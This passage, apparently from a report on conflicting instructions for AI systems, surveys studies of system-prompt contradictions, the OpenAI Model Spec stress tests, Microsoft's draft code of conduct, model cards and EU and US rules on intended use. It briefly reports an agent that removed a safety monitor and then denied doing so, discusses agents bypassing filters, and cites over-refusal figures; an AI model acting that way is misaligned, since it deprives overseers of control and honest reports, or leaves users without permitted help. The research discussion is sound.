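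A larger experiment found no effect from a contradictory instruction. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the main instruction was to begin every function (a self-contained piece of code) with a particular comment. In some sessions, a second file forbade comments inside functions. The agent followed the main instruction 63.7% of the time without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. Compliance varied far more with the kind of work, from 71.3% when the agent built a new page to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

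McMillan's result may not apply to more evenly matched instructions. The instruction to include the comment was specific and justified by an internal audit system, while the ban was a general preference for clean code, so there was good reason to favour the first. In the experiment, an agent also failed to follow an instruction more than a third of the time when nothing contradicted it, so not every failure should be blamed on a conflict.

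In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models were much less likely to meet a requirement after a contradictory one of the same kind was added. Models were also more likely to follow whichever requirement came later in the text. The researchers started with 100 writing tasks, added detailed requirements to each, and then added requirements that contradicted these. One task asked for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

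If the housing chatbot behaves this way, the lawyers' line has an advantage because an engineer added it at the end. The next person to add a line at the bottom could take that advantage away without meaning to.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, November 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on system prompts that assigned two opposed roles, such as helpful and cautious, with equal authority. The order of the roles had little effect. The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, compromised in 30%, gave a separate answer for each role in 23%, and refused in 2%.

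Answers regularly favoured some roles over others. When a prompt asked for both a buyer's and a seller's point of view, one-sided answers favoured the buyer far more often, and most of the apparent compromises leaned towards the buyer too. Naming the two roles separately in the prompt led to more answers that kept the two views separate, while blending the roles' traits led to more one-sided answers. An engineer who rephrases such a prompt for style may therefore change which role the answers favour.

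A stated ranking helps only if the model follows it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some models gave the system prompt priority, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it in only 10% of trials.

### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Models often recognise a contradiction but don't mention it. In tests by He and colleagues, models were asked whether a set of instructions contained a conflict. GPT-4o scored 84.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that combines how many conflicts a model finds with how many of the conflicts it reports are real. When the models were only asked to do the task, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, but alerted the user only 45% of the time, usually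 by asking which requirement to follow.

These models are more than a year old, but the gap persists in the newer study. When Lee and colleagues asked models whether the two roles were compatible, 96% of answers mentioned the conflict, compared with half of answers in ordinary tasks. The researchers did not test the largest models.

An alert in the housing department's chat window, such as "my instructions conflict on this point," would reach a tenant, who can't see or change the system prompt. The alert needs to reach the product lead and the lawyers, perhaps through a log that the chatbot writes to whenever two rules seem to apply.

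Telling a model to look for conflicts can make it ask unnecessary questions. He et al. added a warning that told models to check for contradictions and ask before continuing. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on about 96% of tasks with a conflict, but also on about 40% of tasks without one. A chatbot that questioned so many harmless requests would soon annoy people, and an engineer would probably remove the warning.

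A narrower request seems to work better. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects whose written instructions no longer matched their code. It recommends one sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code and point out each mismatch in its final reply. With that sentence, both agents in the study reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Because the agent already knows which source to follow, it can finish the job, and the programmer still learns what to correct. This approach wouldn't settle a dispute between the product lead and the lawyers unless they had already agreed whose position the agent should follow.

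### What a prompt checker can find

Software developers have long used *linters* to find likely mistakes in code without running it. Prompts need a similar check because people edit them so often. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how prompts change in software projects, found that edits can introduce contradictions. Of 101 projects with documented changes, only seven had enough tests and examples for the researchers to compare an edit's intended and actual effects.

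*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the instruction files of 100 popular projects. The model flagged 28 for contradictions, and one of the researchers read each case and confirmed 16 (57%). In a typical case, a file told the agent to put new components in one folder, and a later instruction in the same file named a different folder. Anyone would want to fix such a mistake, and it can be explained without any disagreement between teams.

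The study doesn't establish how many contradictions the model missed. Its results do support checking long files first, because 81% of the files with confirmed contradictions had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. This is expected, since doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict. Anthropic advises keeping such files under 200 lines, giving each an owner, and reviewing changes to them as carefully as changes to code.

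A stricter approach is to write prompts in a controlled form of English with fixed grammar, which an ordinary program can check. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) tested such a checker on 47 cases, and it got all of them right, including an error that a language model had repeatedly missed. But the cases tested whether prompts followed the language's rules, so they don't show that the checker can detect incompatible policies. The lawyers would also have to learn the controlled language or trust somebody to translate.

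Some tools go further and rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* describes one that removes contradictions, as well as mismatches between instructions and examples. This is convenient when the contradiction is between two folder names. But deleting either "Answer every question" or "Do not give legal advice" from the housing department's prompt settles a question that is the city's to decide. Whoever runs the tool should at least show both sides what it removed.

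All these methods work best on open contradictions, where one line requires what another forbids. Grok's three lines would be harder to catch. The only thing they forbid is repeating information from the original post, and none contradicts an instruction to be truthful until Grok has to reply to a thread full of hate speech. The housing prompt poses a similar problem, because a checker that reads only the prompt won't see the city's definition of legal advice.

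A team should check the assembled prompt after every update, because a saved prompt file may not match what the model receives. Grok's lines arrived through an update to other code, and Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from separate pieces when it starts. The team should then run the model on difficult cases, since only a run can show how it behaves. For Grok, that would have meant having it reply to a few extremist threads before the update went live on 7 July.

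Even a perfect checker would compare only sentences. It could flag "always" and "never" in the same prompt, but it couldn't tell whether someone forgot an exception or the team disagreed. It would also pass a consistent prompt that half the team has never read, and it would miss a conflict between the prompt and a filter, a test or a reward signal unless it was given those too. When it flags a line, the useful next step is to find out who wanted that line and whether they still do.

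## Contradictions in published rules for model behaviour

A contradiction in a behaviour specification can affect every product built on the model, while one in a system prompt affects only that product. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most closely studied behaviour specification. It had a rule against flattery, but OpenAI still released a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because no launch test enforced the rule. Researchers have since examined whether any reply could satisfy all of the Model Spec's rules at once.

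### What the Model Spec is for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people rather than models. Staff in research, product, policy and legal teams use it to propose and review changes, and outsiders can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or intended. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, so they fall short of parts of it.

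The Spec resolves conflicts between instructions through a *chain of command*. Every rule in the Spec and every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. A few hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" overrides the default against abuse.

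The chain of command resolves conflicts between rules at different levels. Two rules at the same level can still conflict, and OpenAI wants its writers to point out such cases where practical. For instance, the Model Spec acknowledges that honesty can conflict with warmth, and it rules out white lies.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to its published rules for model behaviour, and anyone at the company can suggest a change. According to OpenAI, staff can often agree once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. The housing department's lawyers and product lead never did this. OpenAI gives no example of a dispute resolved this way, so it's hard to judge how often it works.

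### How the text reaches a model

A developer can turn written principles into training examples by having a model draft an answer, criticise the draft against a principle and rewrite it. The model then learns from the rewritten answers. In an early version of this method, which Anthropic used for its Claude models, the model drew one principle from the list each time. If two principles conflict, one training step can therefore undo part of another.

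The rules also reach the model being trained through graders, who may be people or other models, because the graders' choices feed the reward signal. Some developers break the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains profanity, and calculate the reward from the answers. OpenAI also uses *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason through the written rules before it replies.

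The same text is then used to mark evaluations. If a passage is ambiguous, the people or models that produce the training data may interpret it differently from those that mark the evaluations.

### What graders have to decide for themselves

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much a set of principles leaves to the grader. They compared pairs of answers against 21 principles. For each pair, a principle can favour one answer, favour the other or favour neither, which gives three possible results:

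| Result | What the principles do | What the grader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one favours an answer and none favours the other | Follow the principles |
| Conflict | At least two favour different answers | Decide which principle wins |
| Indifference | None favours either answer | Choose on some other ground |

Suppose a model could tell someone with a headache either "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor". A principle of helpfulness favours the first answer, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second. The grader has to rank the two, and usually no one records the reason.

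In two widely used datasets of human judgements about harmful answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers. Where the principles agreed on the better answer, people still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in Peking University's. Reward models that the researchers trained on these judgements did the same in about 22% and 13% of cases, respectively.

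Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is a little unfair to the graders. The graders had never seen the 21 principles, which the researchers applied afterwards, and Anthropic had deliberately let its workers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that figure largely reflects consistency with its own judgements, because it had also decided what each principle favoured.

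Longer rulebooks don't remove this discretion. A new principle may cover cases the others didn't, but it may also conflict with them. Making a principle narrower reduces conflict but leaves more cases uncovered. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that somebody always has to interpret a general rule before applying it to a particular case, and that graders should record their reasons, as judges do. Without that record, two graders who chose the same answer for opposite reasons appear to agree.

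### Three hundred thousand difficult requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote new requests designed to make rules conflict, whereas Buyl and colleagues had worked with existing answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. Three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) each turned about a third of the pairs into requests that no reply could answer without trading one value against the other.

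Many of the first requests were too mild to force a choice, so the researchers had the models write two more versions of each, in which the user already leans towards one of the values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, including 300,000 that differed enough to draw different behaviour from models.

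Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, describing a typical answer at each point from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It then matched each answer to a point on the scale. The researchers used this method because models give unreliable scores when asked for a number directly.

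The disagreement score D is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

A scenario counted as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5. If six models score 5 for obeying the user and six score 2, every model is 1.5 away from the mean of 3.5, so D is at least 1.5 and the scenario qualifies. If 11 models score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is only 1.38. The measure therefore mostly selects scenarios that divide the models into groups, and tends to miss those where a single model differs from the rest.

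At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

### Where every OpenAI model broke the rules

Zhang and colleagues then checked replies from the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed specification available to the public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as graders. Each read the whole Spec, the request and the reply, and judged the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if at least two graders judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

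| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The study's best-known finding is that violations were 5 to 13 times more frequent where models disagreed. A scenario counts as a violation here only if all five models failed. The lower figure comes from the table (5.1% against 1.1%). The higher one compares scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most with those where they disagreed least (9.7% against 0.7%).

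Zhang and colleagues count how often all five OpenAI models fail to comply with the Spec in the same scenario. If the models try five different approaches and the rules are clear, at least one approach should be acceptable. When none is, the rules may not permit any answer. But even in the most divisive scenarios, at least one model passed about 90% of the time, so the Spec usually permitted some answer.

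The graders often disagreed. Of 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% as failing, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 gave the same verdict 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%.

These rates look better than they are, because graders who fail about 40% of replies will often agree by luck. Two graders picking at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

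κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.42 is moderate.

The researchers read the disputed cases and found that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than oversights. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the reply compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. The Spec required factual accuracy but apparently didn't make clear whether an omission could violate that requirement.

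### An essay against vaccines

In another scenario, a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The Spec told models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, with no topic off limits. It also required factual accuracy. All five OpenAI models refused, and the check found that they had broken the rules on presenting opinions.

| Reply | Rule on presenting any opinion | Rule on factual accuracy |
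|---|---|---|
| Write the essay as asked | Met | Broken, if the essay states falsehoods as facts |
| Refuse | Broken | Met |

The conflict depends on whether the claim about vaccines is classed as an opinion or a factual error, just as the housing department's conflict depended on whether explaining an eviction notice is legal advice. Many people hold the view, so it can be classed as an opinion, but the medical evidence contradicts it. If the Spec treated it only as a factual error, the rule on opinions wouldn't apply and refusing would be allowed.

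Zhang and colleagues point to an example in the Spec in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections, and argue that it should treat the essay the same way. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely truthful, whereas this essay can't make its case without misleading the reader. A reply that writes the essay but labels it as a one-sided exercise might satisfy both rules if the accuracy rule allows for text written in someone else's voice, which the Spec could clarify with one more sentence.

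The five models behaved alike here, so a search for disagreement among them would have missed the problem. Disagreement is a useful place to start looking for contradictions, but developers also need to check cases where every model makes the same choice.

### Other reasons for models to disagree

Some of the disagreement isn't evidence about the Model Spec, because Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't train their models to follow it. A split between Claude and GPT-4.1, for example, may only reflect their companies' different aims. Zhang and colleagues accept that such differences can come from the training data as well as from the rules. Comparing the five OpenAI models with each other is fairer, though they still differ in size and training.

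OpenAI lists reasons why a model may depart from the Spec, and contradictions are not among them. Training may lag behind a new version of the text, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or never cover an unusual request. A model may also learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Any of these could make five models respond in five different ways to a clear rule.

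A hard case can also produce both disagreement between models and rule violations. If someone asks how to price a product in poor and rich regions, models may reasonably weigh fairness and profit differently, and a grader with a long rulebook can probably find fault with every reply. Wording the rules better might not help much, because people who understand them perfectly would still disagree.

Results also depend on how researchers put the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Much of what looks like a firm priority therefore seems to come from forcing a choice. The stress test allowed free-form answers, but about two-thirds of its requests came from users with a deliberate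 bias, so models probably disagree less often in ordinary conversations.

For a stronger test, researchers could clarify one passage, such as the rule on accuracy, and ask the same graders to mark the same 5,000 replies again. If agreement rose, the old wording was part of the problem. To find out whether the old wording also affected the models' behaviour, they would have to train one copy of a model on each version, which is much more expensive.

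None of this shows what the Spec's writers thought. As with a system prompt, one person could have written the rules on accuracy and opinion without noticing that they conflict. The Spec has dozens of contributors, so different people may also have written the two rules for different purposes. Outsiders can compare published versions to see what changed, but they can't see who wanted the change or who objected. The stress test is therefore fairly good evidence on the third of the four questions, whether the artefacts conflicted, and no evidence on the first. On the fourth, it shows failures in invented scenarios but provides no evidence that a real user met one.

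### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

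The chain of command remains, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can still change most rules. The change is therefore smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Leaving more to a model's judgement helps most when nobody foresaw the conflict between its instructions. The housing chatbot's prompt requires an answer to every question and forbids legal advice. A model that interprets both instructions by their purpose might tell a tenant that eviction notices carry deadlines, decline to say whether this one is valid, and give the number of the advice line. The lawyers and the product lead might both accept that answer.

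The problem is that the model then decides a question the team never debated, and may decide it differently next time. The new Spec warns about a version of this danger, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user wants to send an angry email, GPT can mention that the user may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

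Judgement is also harder to grade. Two people can easily agree on whether a model sent an email, but may disagree about whether it raised the right concern with enough tact. Rules that ask for more judgement may well lower the agreement between graders, which was already only moderate.

Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of the five values, but that they often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This matters because whoever writes an example of a hard case has to commit to an answer. OpenAI itself had written in March that good examples should show difficult conflicts and take a clear stance on them.

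### Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Reuters, 2026).

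*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

Microsoft's rule settles one common conflict in advance. If an agent can finish a job only by bypassing a filter, it should stop. A grader can check the logs to see whether it did, and a developer can predict the result without knowing how the model reads the situation. In the housing department, a model following this rule would refuse to rephrase legal advice to get it past the lawyers' filter.

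A model that always stops at a rule will leave some work unfinished, including work that everyone would have wanted done, because some rules are mistaken. A tenant with ten days left, for example, might get nothing because somebody made a filter too broad. The loss is smaller if the model reports which rule stopped it to someone who can fix that rule.

Putting human control first also doesn't settle which person a model should obey when two disagree. The city's lawyers and its product lead both have authority over the chatbot, and each would say the model should obey them. OpenAI's chain of command has the same gap, because both sides' instructions arrive in the same system prompt and carry the same authority. Published rules can rank the developer above the user, but the developer still has to resolve its own disagreement about what the model should do.

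### Tests of the rules since 2025

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI also uses the tests to check whether models interpret the rules as intended. It reports that newer models comply more than older ones. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them.

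Testing many rules one at a time may not show how they interact. A model could pass one scenario on accuracy and another on presenting opinions, and still have no acceptable reply to the request about vaccines. Zhang and colleagues found that many violations arose from trade-offs between principles, which is a good reason to test pairs of rules as well.

Razeghi adds that a test built from ready-made answers can miss what a model does in use. A test that offers only an answer and a refusal can't show how often the model would have asked a question instead. If 30% of a model's real replies are of a kind the test leaves out, the measured failure rate could be wrong by up to 30 percentage points, even if the other 70% match the test perfectly. The stress test largely avoids this by letting models write their own replies, though other models wrote the requests.

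Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values in the system prompt, then had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the choices match the ranking, and Claude models became less consistent. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar method improved alignment by about 23% with three values, but only about 4% with six drawn from the Model Spec. Training models on the values may work better than putting them in a prompt, as these experiments did, and OpenAI says it is exploring new methods for such training.

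The March tests predate OpenAI's October text, and Microsoft has not yet used its draft in training. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. A week before publishing it, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin reports. The new Spec requires models to be honest and to support human oversight, and these requirements did not conflict in this case.

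## Statements of intended use, from model cards to law

A statement of intended use covers what one model or product is for, who should use it, and what nobody should use it for. It is usually much shorter than a behaviour specification. If the housing department's product lead and lawyers had written one together, they might have discovered in the first week that they had different chatbots in mind. They might also have missed the disagreement by settling on a sentence vague enough to suit them both.

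### Three fields on a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages, called a *model card*, with every trained model they release. The section on intended use has three fields:

- *Primary intended uses* are the tasks the developers had in mind. They can define these as broadly or narrowly as they like. A model might identify plants anywhere in the world, for example, or only in the Pacific Northwest.
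- *Primary intended users* might be hobbyists or businesses.
- *Out-of-scope uses* are tasks that people might wrongly try the model on. The idea came from warning labels on food and toys.

One of the two sample cards Mitchell and colleagues wrote is for a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment seems. Its intended uses include helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments, but fully automated moderation is out of scope. A product manager who wanted the model to delete comments by itself would have to object to that restriction or drop the plan. Teams could still disagree about what counts as fully automated, because a moderator could approve hundreds of deletions an hour without reading them.

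The other card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs and is intended particularly for younger audiences. The test data listed on the same card consists of photographs of celebrities, so readers can ask whether a good score on celebrities predicts a good score on teenagers' selfies.

The card also has a section on how the developers measured success, where Mitchell and colleagues recommend stating which kinds of error the developers prioritized and why. The team behind the health app for people with diabetes had never discussed whether an unnecessary reminder was worse than a missing one, and filling in this section would have raised the question.

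A model card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term, and also recommended outside audits.

### How often developers complete the fields

Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, which has guidelines for writing model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% covered training, 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation.

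The researchers then used software to sort the sentences in each section by theme. The percentages below are shares of the sections on uses that developers had filled in:

| Theme | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | 58.2% | 82.1% |
| How to install or run it | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| What people should not use it for | 8.1% | 44.6% |

Only about one in 12 developers who wrote about uses ruled any out. This is unfortunate, because an exclusion is the entry most likely to make a colleague object. Exclusions may also be hard to write, since the sections on uses and limitations were the most difficult in Hugging Face's study of its users.

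Counting themes doesn't show how specific the text is. One developer described a model for generating tweets about Indian politics. That names the task precisely, but a campaign manager and a researcher studying propaganda could both read it as permission. *Building Trust* (2024) similarly objects that the fields cover who should use a model and for what, but not how. It proposes adding a field for known problems that the developer doesn't intend to fix.

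*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 varied model cards from Hugging Face. Roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. The 60% figure doesn't show that developers have improved since 2022, because the sample was small and the 8.1% above is a share of completed sections, not of cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, which makes models hard to compare.

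*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 AI bills of materials, each of which lists a model's components and documentation. Software generated these lists from the models' pages on Hugging Face. The part that records model-card information was on average only 19.51% complete. That average includes every field on the card, so the rate for intended use alone could be higher or lower.

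Audits of model cards can also miss what developers write elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers of code-writing models disclose ethical matters, found no entry for carbon emissions on any of 26 cards, though the models' technical papers contained more about the environment. A statement of intended use could likewise be in a linked manual instead of on the card.

Mamirov and colleagues partly blame the way companies divide the work. Engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk and communications teams on what the public hears, so the information stays in separate places. This explanation is plausible and fits what researchers have heard from development teams, but Mamirov and colleagues examined documents and didn't interview the people who wrote them. They also graded how detailed each entry was and found that entries on safety and bias were often superficial.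 But a team can write detailed entries and still disagree about what the words mean.

### How EU law determines a purpose

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and the strictest duties short of a ban fall on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, which *Article 3* of the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The *provider* is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name.

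Four kinds of material count as evidence of that purpose: the instructions for use, promotional or sales material, the provider's statements, and the technical documentation. Different departments usually write them. Suppose a company sells an AI writing assistant to businesses:

| Document | Written by | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Lawyers | A ban on using the product to select job applicants |
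| Sales presentation | Sales team | A recruiter ranking 200 CVs in a minute |
| Instructions for use | Support team | "Works with any business document" |
| Technical documentation | Engineers | Test results for emails and meeting notes |

The lawyers may believe they have kept the product out of the high-risk category, while the sales team may believe that ranking CVs is its best feature, even though the engineers haven't tested it on CVs.

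Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the company couldn't rely on its terms of service, because banning a use there is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Limits on use should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The assistant would probably count as high-risk, so the company would have duties that neither its lawyers nor its engineers had prepared for.

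The same reasoning applies when nobody has promoted a risky use. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include them. The Commission says this applies particularly when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

The housing department's prompt and legal policy could contradict each other for months before a tenant exposed the conflict. Under the AI Act, an authority can find such a contradiction by comparing the documents, without waiting for a failure. The company therefore has a reason to make one person responsible for reading all four documents together, with the power to change them.

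But the authority resolves the contradiction by looking at what the documents convey, and doesn't need to know what the builders thought. A careless slide could have the same legal effect as a year-long dispute between the sales and legal teams, so finding that a system's purpose is broader than its terms suggest would not show that anyone disagreed.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the choice of purpose also affects how well the system performs under the Act. If the purpose includes ranking CVs, the engineers' good results on meeting notes are little evidence of performance.

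The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

### Uses the provider didn't intend

The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from predictable interaction with other systems. One example would be a tenant who asks the housing chatbot for legal advice despite a notice above the chat window saying "not for legal advice". The notice puts the question outside the intended purpose but doesn't make it less predictable.

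The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, prohibits certain systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this use, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material when the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it. A provider of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by stating a different purpose.

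Elsewhere, the stated purpose matters more. The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because they perform a safety function in a product. The Omnibus narrows this category to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and excludes those meant only for convenience or user assistance. If a carmaker's engineers regard a drowsiness detector as a safety feature but its marketing team sells it as a comfort feature, the company has to decide which it is.

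### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer can also give a system a new purpose. Under the amended rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

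CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs, although Microsoft has forbidden this use. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry quoted in the article, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb".

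It is less clear who sets the purpose of a general-purpose tool. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, because the user decides what to do with it. The Commission's draft puts more responsibility on the provider, at least when the provider advertises the tool for every use and excludes none. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) agrees that the purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to discern. A supplier and its customer could each sincerely believe the other is responsible, much as NEDA and Cass believed opposite things about what their contract allowed.

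An upgrade can also change a system's purpose. The Act's definition of a *substantial modification* includes an unplanned change that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Tessa's move from a scripted course to open questions about food is this kind of change, although the resulting duties would apply only to a high-risk system.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include the rule on changing a system's purpose.

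| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | 2 February 2025 |
| Makers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them which tasks the models are for | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Ban on the sexual material described above | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including the rule on changing a purpose | 2 December 2027 |
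| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier dates come from the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the December ban.

The company with the writing assistant has another year before it must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it will then need technical documentation that begins with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

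Makers of general-purpose models already have a narrower duty. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the information they must give to companies that build on their models, including the models' intended tasks and an acceptable use policy. A maker can meet this duty with a very broad description, which leaves its customers to decide what their own products are for.

### Medical devices in the United States

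American regulators have argued about intended use for much longer, because it helps decide whether a product is a medical device. The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a device's labelling. Their words, the device's design, or the circumstances in which they distribute it can show that intent.

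Suppose a company labels a sleep app "for general wellness". The app sounds an alarm when the user stops breathing, and the company's sales staff visit only clinics that treat breathing disorders. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could argue from the design and the sales visits that the company intends the app to detect a disorder. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that the agency no longer needs a medical claim from the company to reach that conclusion.

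As written, the EU definition is narrower because it depends on information the provider supplies, so the American rule would more easily cover an app whose behaviour contradicted its brochure. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the EU's evidence includes the technical documentation, where engineers describe what they built.

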